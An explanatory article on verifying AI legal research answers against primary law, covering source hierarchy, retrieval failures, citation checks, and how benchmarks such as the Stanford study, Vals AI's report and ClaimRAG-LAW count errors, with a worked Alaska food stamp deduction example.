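# Checking AI-generated legal answers against statutes and regulations: methods, cost and disagreement between reviewers

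## What does it mean to check a legal answer against the law itself?

AI legal research tools answer questions in plain English, such as whether a given state pays unemployment benefits to people who want only part-time work, and cite statutes, regulations or court decisions. Checking such an answer against the law means reading the cited text. Confirming that a citation is real takes a few seconds, but confirming that the answer states the law correctly may require redoing much of the research, because the rule that decides a case is often spread across several provisions and the citation leads to only one of them.

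### Which texts are the law

Lawyers distinguish primary sources, which the University of Illinois College of Law describes as the law itself, from secondary sources such as textbooks and practice guides. A secondary source may persuade a court but never binds one, according to Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide*. So a checker who confirms an AI answer against a practice guide has compared it with another summary of the law rather than with the law itself.

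In the United States, each branch of government makes its own kind of primary source: legislatures pass statutes, executive agencies write regulations to implement them, and courts issue opinions. A constitution ranks above all three. Statutes come next and typically control over other sources, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's *The United States Legal System*, an introductory textbook chapter. Regulations rank below the statutes they implement. Agency interpretations, which are the letters, bulletins and manuals in which an agency explains how it reads the law, rank lower still. WCET SAN's *Legal Authority of Policy Elements* (2025), a short guide to policy documents, lists these separately as material without independent legal effect.

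Court decisions don't fit neatly on this ladder. Judges are supposed to apply statutes, not outrank them, and yet in practice a statute means whatever the courts with authority over it have held it to mean. For federal law this now matters more than it used to. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old framework under which judges often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and told them to use their own independent judgment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains. An AI answer that rests on an agency's reading of a federal statute therefore stands on weaker ground than it did in 2023. (The reading may still decide what happens to a person whose claim is on that agency's desk.)

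Federal and state law both apply within a state, and each of the fifty states has its own code (its statutes arranged by subject). An AI-generated answer can therefore cite a real provision that doesn't answer the question because it comes from the wrong state.

The wording of a federal statute exists in more than one version. Congress passes statutes one at a time, and an office of the House of Representatives then sorts their lasting provisions into the 54 titles of the United States Code. Congress has enacted 27 of those titles as law in their own right, according to the Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code*, updated in November 2026. The other titles are only presumptive evidence of the law, and the original statute prevails if the two differ. The annotated editions that Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw) and LexisNexis publish are unofficial, so the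 page that a legal database opens is often, strictly speaking, a good copy of the law rather than the law itself. These distinctions won't change the answer to most questions, and the code is more practical to use because it includes later amendments.

### Why one provision is rarely enough

An AI-generated legal answer can quote a provision accurately and still be wrong if it misses a definition elsewhere in the statute. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an employee who had reported suspected securities violations to his managers, but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission, sued for retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform statute. The anti-retaliation provision, read alone, seemed to cover internal reports like his. But the same section defined "whistleblower" as someone who reports to the Commission, and the Supreme Court held that the definition controlled,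 so he had no claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2022) uses the case to show that a statutory definition displaces a word's everyday meaning.

Legal definitions also have limited scope. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code, for example, defines terms only for Chapter 41. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) use it in *What Is the Law?* to illustrate a problem they met while building STARA, a Stanford system that searches whole legal codes. Software that cuts a code into passages and reads each one separately will miss definitions that are in a different passage. Many subsections are also list items rather than full sentences, and the opening words needed to understand them are in a parent provision some way above.

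Cross-references point to definitions, qualifying conditions or established procedures elsewhere in the law, as *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (2010) describes. Exceptions often directly follow the rule they limit, but not always, and some have exceptions of their own.

Checking an answer also means checking whether the law was in force at the relevant time. A federal statute takes effect on enactment and stays in force until Congress repeals or replaces it, unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress often sets a later starting date, a transitional period, or a sunset provision that ends the law on a fixed day. An expired rule can stay in the code for years. Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reported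 it as a method the state uses.

### How a tool arrives at a cited answer

Many legal AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, often by converting the question and the documents into lists of numbers that partly represent their meaning and finding close matches. It then passes the question and the retrieved text to a language model, which writes the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam, because the model can work from the retrieved text instead of relying on imperfect recall of its training data.

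Both steps can go wrong. Retrieval mostly works by similarity of wording, which doesn't guarantee legal relevance. A provision may match the question almost word for word but belong to another state, or apply only under a condition that the question doesn't meet. The search may also miss the definition that settles the matter because it shares few words with the question.

A model can misstate the law even when the right text is available. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) gives an example from unemployment insurance. Under one test in both Colorado and federal law, an employer is anyone who employs someone on each of 20 days, each in a different week. The two laws word this test almost identically, but Google's Gemini, one of five models tested, gave the Colorado threshold as 20 days and the federal threshold as 20 weeks. That model is long out of date, but this kind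 of mistake still matters because only a person who reads both texts will catch it.

### Three questions to ask of a citation

A checker can ask whether the cited provision exists (the existence check), whether its text supports the answer (the support check), and whether it is the governing and complete law on the question (the governing-law check). Each check is harder than the one before. The example below uses an invented state, statute and answer to show the difference.

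> **Arden Labor Code (invented)**
>
> § 301. In this chapter, "part-time work" means work of at least 20 but fewer than 35 hours a week.
>
> § 310(a). To receive benefits, a claimant must be available for full-time work.
>
> § 310(b). Subsection (a) does not apply to a claimant who seeks part-time work, if most of the claimant's work in the past year was part-time work.
>
> § 388. Section 310(b) applies only to claims filed before January 1, 2025.

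In 2026 a woman in Arden loses a 15-hour-a-week job. She wants another with the same hours and asks an AI tool whether she can claim benefits. The tool replies with a link and says that she can, because § 310(b) exempts people who seek part-time work if most of their work in the past year was part-time.

The existence check takes one click. The link opens § 310(b) of the Arden code, so the provision exists. If the tool had cited § 312, which does not exist, the answer would have failed this check.

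For the support check, the reader compares the answer's account of § 310(b) with the section's text. The answer fairly paraphrases the section and includes its condition. If the tool had left out the "if" clause and written that anyone who seeks part-time work is exempt, the citation would still be genuine, but the statement would be wrong.

The answer fails the governing-law check for two reasons. Fifteen hours a week isn't "part-time work" under § 301, so the exemption never covered her. And under § 388, the exemption ended for claims filed from 2025 on. Neither section is on the page that the link opens, and nothing in § 310(b) points to them. Even after finding both sections, the checker can't safely conclude that the answer is wrong, because Arden's labor department may have issued a regulation under some other power that helps her, or a court may have struck down § 388. Unlike the existence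 check, which ends when the page loads, the governing-law check ends when the checker judges that further searching isn't worthwhile, and two careful people may judge that differently.

Real answers have failed in each of these ways. Magesh and colleagues show GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, citing a statutory provision that doesn't exist. The Gemini mistake over twenty days and twenty weeks is a failure of support. In another of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and the test comes from it, but the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

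A working link is weak evidence that a legal answer is correct. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In tests published in 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools gave false information, or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement, in between 17% and 33% of their answers. The advertisement and the finding could both be true, because a citation passes the existence check if its link opens a real document, even if that document doesn't support the answer or isn't the governing law.

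### Answer keys, precision and recall

Reading the law for thousands of answers is slow, so testers often score a tool against an answer key, a set of reference answers compiled earlier. Hariri and Ho built a test called LaborBench, with 3,700 questions and answers, from the 2023 edition of a US Department of Labor publication that compares unemployment insurance laws across the states. About half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months updating the publication, which contains some 200 pages of tables. Once a key like this exists, software can mark a new tool's yes-or-no answers almost instantly.

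Using the tables as an answer key is fast, but it can mark correct answers wrong. One table lists the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. To make a yes-or-no question for every state, Hariri and Ho treated the states on the list as "yes" and the rest as "no". If the department's lawyers overlooked a state, the key wrongly lists it as "no", and a tool that finds the provision loses a point. The tables also don't cite the underlying statutes, so a tester who doubts an entry can't simply look it up. Afane and colleagues, who point this out, read the statutes behind one tool's disputed answers and found that many of the apparent errors were gaps in the key.

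Two measures recur in this kind of scoring. Precision is the share of reported findings that are valid. Recall is the share of valid findings that the tool reports. Suppose a key lists 20 states that have some provision, and a tool names 16 states, 12 of them on the list:

- precision = 12 / 16 = 0.75
- recall = 12 / 20 = 0.60

The four extra states are apparent false positives, where the tool answers "yes" and the key has "no". The eight missing states are false negatives. Neither precision nor recall means much without the other. A tool that answers "yes" for all fifty states has perfect recall, but its precision is 20 / 50, or 0.40. Afane and colleagues include such a baseline in their comparison, and on their questions it has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50.

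Suppose somebody reads the statutes of the four extra states and finds that three of them do have the provision. There are now 23 known states, and the tool found 15 of them. Its precision rises to 15 / 16, or 0.94, and its recall to 15 / 23, or 0.65, though the tool hasn't changed. Even the corrected recall is probably too high, since a state that both the key and the tool missed isn't counted among the 23. Precision is easier to check than recall because a false positive usually comes with a citation that a reader can open and reject, while a false negative has no citation.

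### Who does the checking

Academic researchers check answers to measure how reliable a tool is, so they care about rates over hundreds or thousands of questions. Other researchers were reading statutes systematically before these tools existed. Public health scholars, for example, need every state's licensing rules for teenage drivers as data so they can compare crash rates between states with stricter and looser rules. Anderson, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Statutory Law and Regulations for Empirical Research*, tell such teams to look up the definition of every operative term and to watch for court decisions that affect a statute. They also warn that some legal researchers, unless told otherwise, will read only the provision that a keyword search turns up and ignore the provisions around it. A reviewer with much the same habit would accept the Arden answer.

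Average precision is of little use to a practicing lawyer, who is usually checking one answer for one client. She needs to check that answer against the law that governs the client's facts, and her professional duty to supervise her work covers what an AI tool drafts for her.

Public bodies check legal answers to oversee programs or to change the law. The Labor Department's tables help it supervise state unemployment programs. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the San Francisco City Attorney's Office worked with the Stanford group behind STARA to find every report that the city's legislation requires. The office then consulted city departments and proposed an ordinance to delete or consolidate more than a third of those reports. Missing a provision in this kind of search leaves a pointless duty in place, while misreading one could lead the city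 to repeal it by mistake.

Magesh and colleagues wrote that, as of June 2024, the legal AI vendors LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Casetext had not published clear evidence for their claims about hallucination. Their products are also closed systems, so an outside checker must work mostly from the finished answer and its links.

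## What counts as an error in a legal answer?

An AI-generated answer can state a legal rule correctly but leave out its main exception. It can reach the right conclusion but cite a case about something else, or get one unimportant date wrong in an otherwise good explanation. Researchers disagree about which of these are errors, and published error rates depend heavily on which ones they count. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found errors in 36% of one system's answers under one rule for counting errors, and in 5% of the same answers under another.

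### Correctness and grounding

Magesh and colleagues judged answers on two scales, one of which was correctness. On that scale, an answer is correct if it is true and relevant, incorrect if it contains any false information, and a refusal if the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant.

For correct answers only, the scorers then judged groundedness, meaning whether the citations support what the answer says. Take the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision recognizing the right, is grounded. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. The two scales combine into three final labels:

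| Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

The written instructions for scorers are strict about falsehood and lenient about omission. Any false statement makes an answer incorrect, even if it doesn't matter to the question. But an answer that contains nothing false and leaves out relevant law is "partially correct", and the researchers merged that label into "correct" for their final analysis. So an answer can give half of the relevant law, cite it properly and end up as accurate. An answer that gives all of the law without citations ends up as incomplete. (The word "incomplete" is easy to misread here, because it has nothing to do with how much of the law the answer covers.)

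The line between leaving something out and saying something false isn't always clear. Under the invented Arden code, "a claimant must be available for full-time work" is incomplete because it omits the part-time exemption. For a claimant who qualifies for that exemption, it is also false. Scorers pass the answer if they treat it as incomplete and fail it if they treat it as false.

Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it matches the documents the system retrieved, whatever those documents are. Magesh and colleagues also required the cited source to be law that applies to the question. If a search for Michigan law returns an Ohio statute and the model summarizes it faithfully, the answer is grounded in the usual sense but misgrounded under their definition. Some later work returns to the narrower question of faithfulness. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), for example, uses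 the term "intrinsic hallucination" for cases in which a model is given the authoritative legal text and misstates it.

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular court, place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts such as a case's author, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, to avoid suspicion that they had picked ones the tools got wrong. They ran Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. They ran Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access and granted it only after the first results came out.

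| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and none of these figures applies to a product on sale in December 2026.

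The table still shows why a hallucination rate should be read alongside the share of incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI searched only practice articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers and often had no proper answer to give. Excluding incomplete answers, about one in five Lexis+ AI answers was a hallucination, compared with close to half for Ask Practical Law AI.

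### What vendors meant by "hallucination"

Legal AI companies used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. Magesh and colleagues describe an interview in which a Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve it for invented cases, statutes and regulations, and to treat accuracy as a separate problem. In a December 2023 press release, another executive at the company defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which excludes answers that are only partly false.

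When LexisNexis released the second version of its AI tool in 2024, it said that it was promising hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also describe asking Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a genuine decision from a federal court in Virginia, written by a different judge.

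The narrow definition has some merit, because lawyers have been sanctioned for citing invented cases and anyone can test a promise about links by clicking on them. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement will probably take it as a promise that the answer is correct.

At least one vendor has since adopted a wider test for its own use. In July 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) described an evaluation on 53 research questions with two measures. "Completeness" compares an answer with a list, written by the company's experts, of every element that a good answer needs. "Factuality" measures whether the cited sources provide evidence for each claim in the answer. The factuality measure catches far more than invented cases, but it checks only for support, so a claim that rests on outdated law can still pass. Language models score the answers, and the company calibrated their scoring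 against its experts' scores.

Researchers have divided "misgrounded" into narrower categories. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, has one label for an invented source and another for a real source that doesn't apply or that the model describes wrongly. It also has labels for confusing a source's rank or territory, as when a model uses a local regulation to override a statute, and for citing the right article but the wrong paragraph. These distinctions are useful because a wrong paragraph number wastes a minute of the reader's time, while relying on a local regulation instead of the controlling statute may lose the case. For case citations alone, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) has five types of error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, proposes organizing the whole subject around whether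 a claim has adequate legal support.

### Partial credit and penalties for omission

Vals AI's *VLAIR* legal research report (October 2025) takes the opposite approach to omissions. Vals AI, which tests AI products on professional work, put 200 US legal research questions from law firms to four products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) and to a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

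| Criterion | Weight | Full marks | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 3) | 50% | Correct, with only minor omissions | No response, or wrong in substance |
| Authoritativeness (0 to 3) | 40% | Cites at least the sources in the reference answer | No citations, or none that support the answer |
| Appropriateness (0 to 2) | 10% | Clear and ready to share with a client | No response, or unusable without a major rewrite |

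The middle marks for accuracy, 2 points and 1 point, go to answers that reach the right conclusion but contain mistakes or omissions. An answer gets 2 points if these are too small to cast doubt on the whole, and 1 point if they make it unreliable. For authoritativeness, an answer gets 2 points if its sources are relevant but weaker than those in the reference answer, such as a lower court's decision or a statute that the legislature has since amended. At least two people scored each answer, Vals AI averaged their marks, and a third person verified any zero.

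The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores are averages of marks, so an accuracy score of 80% could mean that 80% of the answers were right or that every answer was mostly right but somewhat flawed.

The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI believes the lawyers lost marks because their short answers left out material in the reference answers. On one question, whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations, the lawyers scored 18% and the AI products between 80% and 100%. The lawyers cited the statute's definition and one court ruling but didn't explain the exceptions. Under the 2024 Stanford rules, a short, true and properly cited answer would have received full credit, so the lawyers' ranking depends partly on the decision to penalize omissions. That decision is defensible, since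 a client asking about a trade association needs to know the exceptions.

The schemes also score refusals differently. The Stanford scheme classes a refusal as incomplete, which is better than wrong. Vals AI's rules give refusals and wrong answers alike a zero for accuracy, so a tool gains nothing by reporting that it can't find the law. In practice the evaluators were sometimes more lenient. ChatGPT earned an average of half a point for referring a user to the Federal Election Commission's website, and the report says the reasons are unknown. A wrong answer can still score 50% under the weights if it cites all the right sources and reads clearly.

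No follow-up to the Vals legal research report appears to have come out in 2026. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, an article on legal.io, says Vals AI planned to automate more of the process while keeping people involved in the scoring.

### Counting answers or counting claims

Every scheme so far except Thomson Reuters's factuality measure judges the answer as a whole. A checker can instead split an answer into claims, each a single statement that can be verified alone, and score those. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, introduced ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of questions for this purpose. It has 149 questions in English about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and reference answers,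 and one legal expert validated them.

The three researchers tested eight systems, pairing two search methods with four language models. The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which matches meanings. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, all of them now old. Software split each answer into claims and checked whether a reference text supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither.

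Whether one counts answers or claims matters most when some systems write more than others. Suppose that 2% of a system's claims are wrong and that the mistakes fall at random. About 10% of its answers will contain a mistake if it makes five claims per answer, and about 30% will if it makes eighteen:

- 5 claims: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10
- 18 claims: 1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30

The GDPR results show the same effect. GPT-5 with BM25 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer, and Mixtral with E5 made 6.0. The share of answers with at least one error was nearly equal, at 20.1% and 21.5%, but errors made up 1.5% of the GPT-5 system's claims and 4.7% of the Mixtral system's. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues similarly suspected that Westlaw's answers had more chances to go wrong because they were longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219.

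The share of answers containing any error is the more useful measure for someone who will act on an entire answer. The share of claims that are wrong is more useful for comparing how carefully two systems write, but it is easier to manipulate, since a system can lower it by padding its answers with obvious truths.

Das and colleagues also apply two definitions of an error. Under the broad rule, a claim counts if it is unsupported or contradicted. Under the strict rule, only a contradicted claim counts. This table gives the percentage of answers with at least one error:

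| System | GDPR, broad | GDPR, strict | French code, broad | French code, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1 | 20.8 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
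| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with E5 is second worst of the eight systems under the broad rule and best under the strict one. Of its 149 answers, 54 had an error under the broad rule and about 8 under the strict rule. Thirty-two of the 54 had only one faulty claim. Das and colleagues read the gap as a sign that this system mostly adds material its sources don't support and seldom contradicts the law.

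If the strict rule counts only some of the errors that the broad rule counts, a system's strict rate can't be higher than its broad rate. In the table, though, it is higher for four of the eight systems on the French questions and for one on the GDPR questions. The mismatch is larger in the paper's check on 142 questions written by another legal expert, where GPT-4 with E5 has a broad rate of 4.2% and a strict rate of 18.3% on the GDPR half. The paper doesn't explain this.

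The likely explanation is that the two rules use different reference texts. The broad claim-level rates match a column in the earlier benchmark paper, in which Das and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. The strict rule may check only whether a claim contradicts the reference answer. If so, the rules would disagree when a system repeats a general provision from a retrieved passage but misses the exception that the reference answer depends on. The claim would count under the strict rule but not under the broad one, because the passage supports it. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers and may be wrong.

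Many claims have support in a retrieved passage but not in the reference answer. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, this was true of about 49% of claims. The reference answers supported 49.6%, and 1.5% had no support in either. If the researchers had compared claims with the reference answers only, the error rate would have been about 50% instead of 1.5%. That would be too high, since much of the difference is presumably true detail that the reference answers left out. The 1.5% rate still misses some errors, because a claim counts as supported even when it rests on a real provision that doesn't govern the question.

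The strict rates also appear to rest on labels from software that missed most of the contradicted claims an expert found. The benchmark paper compares the software's labels with the expert's. In the GDPR sample, the expert found 7 contradicted claims. The software found one of them, and its precision of 2.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 37 others. In the French sample, it found 8 of 24, and about a quarter of the claims it flagged were contradicted. Because of these labelling errors, first place for GPT-5 with E5, which depends on about eight answers, is weak evidence that it performs best.

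Omissions don't count as errors under either rule. The benchmark paper measures them separately, as recall, and treats them as less serious because users may find missing details by searching further. That seems too optimistic when the missing detail is an exception or a definition. The Arden claimant had no reason to look for § 301, because nothing in the answer she received suggested that a definition was missing.

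### When the answer key is wrong

Most schemes give scorers a way to handle a mistaken reference answer. Vals AI's evaluators could depart from a reference answer that had minor errors. Magesh and colleagues used published answer keys for 70 of their 202 questions. Thirty of those 70 came from Supreme Court cases, and for these they told scorers to look for later overruling decisions where relevant.

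Afane and colleagues, in the 2026 statutory audit, made the quality of the key part of the classification. After reading the statutes, they gave each of STARA's apparent false positives one of three labels:

- **Gap in the answer key:** the provision exists, STARA was right, and the Labor Department's lawyers had missed it.
- **Reasoning error:** STARA cited a real provision and drew a conclusion that the text doesn't support.
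- **System error:** STARA cited a provision from the wrong state, which happened in two of 181 cases.

These labels give the reason an answer differs from the key. They don't cover the quality of the answer's prose or the provisions that STARA missed, which the researchers analysed separately as false negatives.

Afane and colleagues usually use "omission" to mean something the department's attorneys left out of the answer key, whereas in Vals AI's rules it means something left out of the answer being graded. So when Afane and colleagues write that many apparent errors are omissions, they are defending the AI system, but a reader who has just read the Vals AI report could easily take this as criticism.

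### One answer under each scheme

STARA's answer about Michigan's expired benefit formula is a good test because it mixes a true statement with a false one. Asked how states calculate weekly unemployment benefits, STARA answered that Michigan uses a weekly wage method. It cited section 421.27 and gave the weekly rate as 67% of a person's average after-tax weekly wage for benefit years beginning before October 1, 2000. This describes the section accurately, but the claim that Michigan uses the method is more than two decades out of date.

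Of the labels below, only the statutory audit's comes from the researchers themselves. The others follow from treating the answer as two claims and applying each scheme's published rules.

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's promise of real, linked sources | No error | Section 421.27 exists |
| Magesh and colleagues | Hallucinated | One false statement is enough |
| Afane and colleagues | Reasoning error | Real provision, unsupported conclusion |
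| Das and colleagues, broad | Error in 1 of 2 claims | The section doesn't support the present-tense claim |
| Das and colleagues, strict | Depends on the reference text | See below |
| Vals AI | About 37% | 0 of 3 for accuracy, 2 of 3 for authoritativeness, 2 of 2 for appropriateness |

Under the strict rule, the result depends on what the scorer compares the answer with. The passage that STARA quoted covers only benefit years before October 2000, so it doesn't contradict the claim that Michigan uses the method now. A reference answer that gave the current formula would contradict that claim. The Vals AI score is based on the assumption that the scorer has such a reference answer and that the evaluator gives 2 points for citing superseded law and full marks for clarity.

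A small change in an answer's wording can affect its label as much as the choice of scheme. For Indiana, STARA also answered "yes" based on an expired rule, but it explained that the state "historically used" a method based on a worker's highest-paid quarter, for claims filed before July 2012. Afane and colleagues list this as a reasoning error too, while noting that the question never specified whether expired rules count. Everything in the explanation is true, so a scorer using the Stanford rules could call the answer partially correct, which would make the final label "accurate". Another could call it unhelpful because it doesn't say what Indiana does now, and label it "incomplete". A third could treat the "yes" as a false statement about current law and label it "hallucinated".

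## How is a check carried out, step by step?

Public health researchers who turn statutes into data follow a set procedure called policy surveillance. A team collects many jurisdictions' laws on one subject, answers a fixed list of questions about each from the text (a step known as coding), and repeats the work as the laws change. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research teaches the method in a series of training modules, and most of it also applies to checking AI-generated answers. The main difference is that the checker starts with an answer instead of deriving one from the law, as a coder does.

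Adapted to that task, the procedure has nine stages:

| Stage | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question, the cut-off date and the admissible sources | Disputes that are really about what the question meant |
| 2. Write the coding rules | Readers who apply different standards to the same text |
| 3. Split the answer into claims | A false conclusion among true statements |
| 4. Open each cited provision in the official code | Invented citations, wrong states, misquoted text |
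| 5. Read its definitions, exceptions and effective dates | Real provisions that don't apply |
| 6. Record a verdict with the decisive words | Verdicts with no text behind them |
| 7. Have a second person read independently | One reader's slips |
| 8. Adjudicate disagreements | Unclear rules that look like careless reading |
| 9. Revise the rules and reread | The same mistake in earlier records |

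A lawyer checking one answer can use only stage 1 and stages 3 to 6. The other stages matter when several people read hundreds of answers and the results will be published as a percentage.

### Fixing the question and the rules

States sometimes give a household more in food stamps (now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) than it is entitled to. The household must repay the excess, which officials call an overissuance. One question in the audit by Afane and colleagues is whether a state has authority to deduct this debt from a person's unemployment benefits. A state counts as a "yes" only if it has explicit authorization that links the two programs.

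Reviewers can still disagree about what counts as a "yes". A statute might allow the deduction only with the debtor's consent, or only after two agencies have agreed who pays the administrative costs. Someone who wants to know what the law permits would count both as "yes", while someone who wants to know what happens to claimants might not. The checker should decide which meaning to use before seeing any answers, to avoid the temptation to choose the one that makes the tool look better or worse.

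The cut-off date matters because an amendment can change the right answer. *Coding the Law* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022) gives the example of New York's fines for using a phone while driving. The maximum fine was $100 until October 27, 2013, and $150 for a first violation from the next day. An answer of "$100" is therefore right for October 27 and wrong for October 28. The center's coders add a new record for each amendment and keep the old one, so the dataset has the correct fine for both dates.

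The checker also has to decide which texts to accept as support for an answer. The Labor Department's tables mark some entries as based on a regulation or an agency's interpretation, and a checker who opens only statutes will wrongly reject those. Asking the agency instead is risky. Anderson and colleagues report error rates above 50% for some of the legal data that researchers had gathered by surveying agency staff.

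Temple's coders aim to "read, observe, and record" the law rather than interpret it. Nobody can do this completely because, as Anderson and colleagues concede, most useful observations about a law depend on some earlier legal judgment. Good rules leave less to each reader's judgment. Suppose a law bans drivers from communicating on wireless telephones, and coders must decide whether it covers a call made through a laptop. One coder thinks a laptop isn't a telephone, another thinks anything that carries speech is one, and both positions are defensible. Anderson and colleagues recommend asking about one visible feature at a time and letting coders answer "not sure". The whole team then reviews those answers, which often leads to a better rule.

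For the food stamp question, this approach tests whether a cited provision covers food stamp debts and whether it lets the unemployment agency withhold benefits to pay them. A "yes" is valid only if the provision passes both tests.

### Alaska: four citations, no power to deduct

Westlaw AI answered that Alaska could make these deductions if the two agencies agreed. It cited three statutes and a regulation. The answer in the answer key was "no".

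Splitting this answer into claims is useful because each citation comes with two claims, a description of the provision and an inference from it. For example, the answer correctly describes section 23.20.401 as a child support statute, and then infers that Alaska can also deduct other debts if a law or agreement authorizes it. The descriptions are mostly fair, so a reader who checked only those might well pass the answer.

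FindLaw has copies of the three statutes, current to January 2025. They are unofficial, and the site tells readers to confirm the text with the state legislature, so a checker would repeat the reading in the official code before closing the record. Here is how the four citations do on the two tests:

| Alaska provision | Covers food stamp debts? | Lets the agency withhold unemployment benefits? |
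|---|---|---|
| § 23.20.401 | No, only child support | Yes |
| § 23.20.085 | No | No |
| § 23.20.390 | No, only overpaid unemployment benefits | Yes |
| 7 AAC 46.021 (regulation) | Yes | No |

None of the four passes both tests. Westlaw AI's answer in effect combined two provisions that give a power to withhold with another that concerns food stamp debt, and presented the result as law.

If anything, section 23.20.401 is evidence against the answer. It sets out in detail how the labor department withholds child support, and subsection (h) limits that term to obligations enforced under the federal child support program. If the department already had a general power to deduct people's debts, the legislature would probably not have needed this section.

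Section 23.20.085, in FindLaw's copy, lets Alaska combine a worker's wages and benefit rights with those earned in other states, and doesn't concern a claimant's debts. Section 23.20.390 is more relevant because it allows the department to deduct overpayments from future benefits, but these are overpayments of unemployment benefits. Subsection (c), as FindLaw reproduces it, extends the section only to unemployment benefits that another state overpaid.

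The regulation takes more work to check. Justia's *Food Stamp Program*, a contents list for that chapter of Alaska's administrative code, lists the regulation as "State options". Sebold (2019), an administrative law judge deciding a food stamp case, describes it as the list of federal food stamp options that Alaska has adopted. According to Afane and colleagues, it describes collection within the food stamp program and gives no authority over unemployment benefits.

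So the citations don't support the answer, but showing that Alaska has no such power would require looking beyond the four provisions. Some of what a checker would find supports the answer key. Alaska generally protects unemployment benefits from creditors. LegalFix's *Assignment void; exemption of benefits* (2019) reproduces a section that voids any assignment of the benefits and exempts them from levy for debts, so a power to deduct would probably need an exception. A 2017 section list on Justia shows entries for child support and income tax withholding just before that section, but none there for food stamps.

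A careful checker would also read the federal rule at 7 C.F.R. § 273.18 before recording a firm "no" for Alaska. The state has repealed its own section on claims against households, as Justia's *Recoupment* shows, but it adopts the federal food stamp regulations at 7 C.F.R. parts 271 to 274 by reference, according to Justia's *Administration of program; scope of regulations*. Those regulations include § 273.18, and a decision by the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings traces the state's duty to collect overissuances to that rule and a federal statute.

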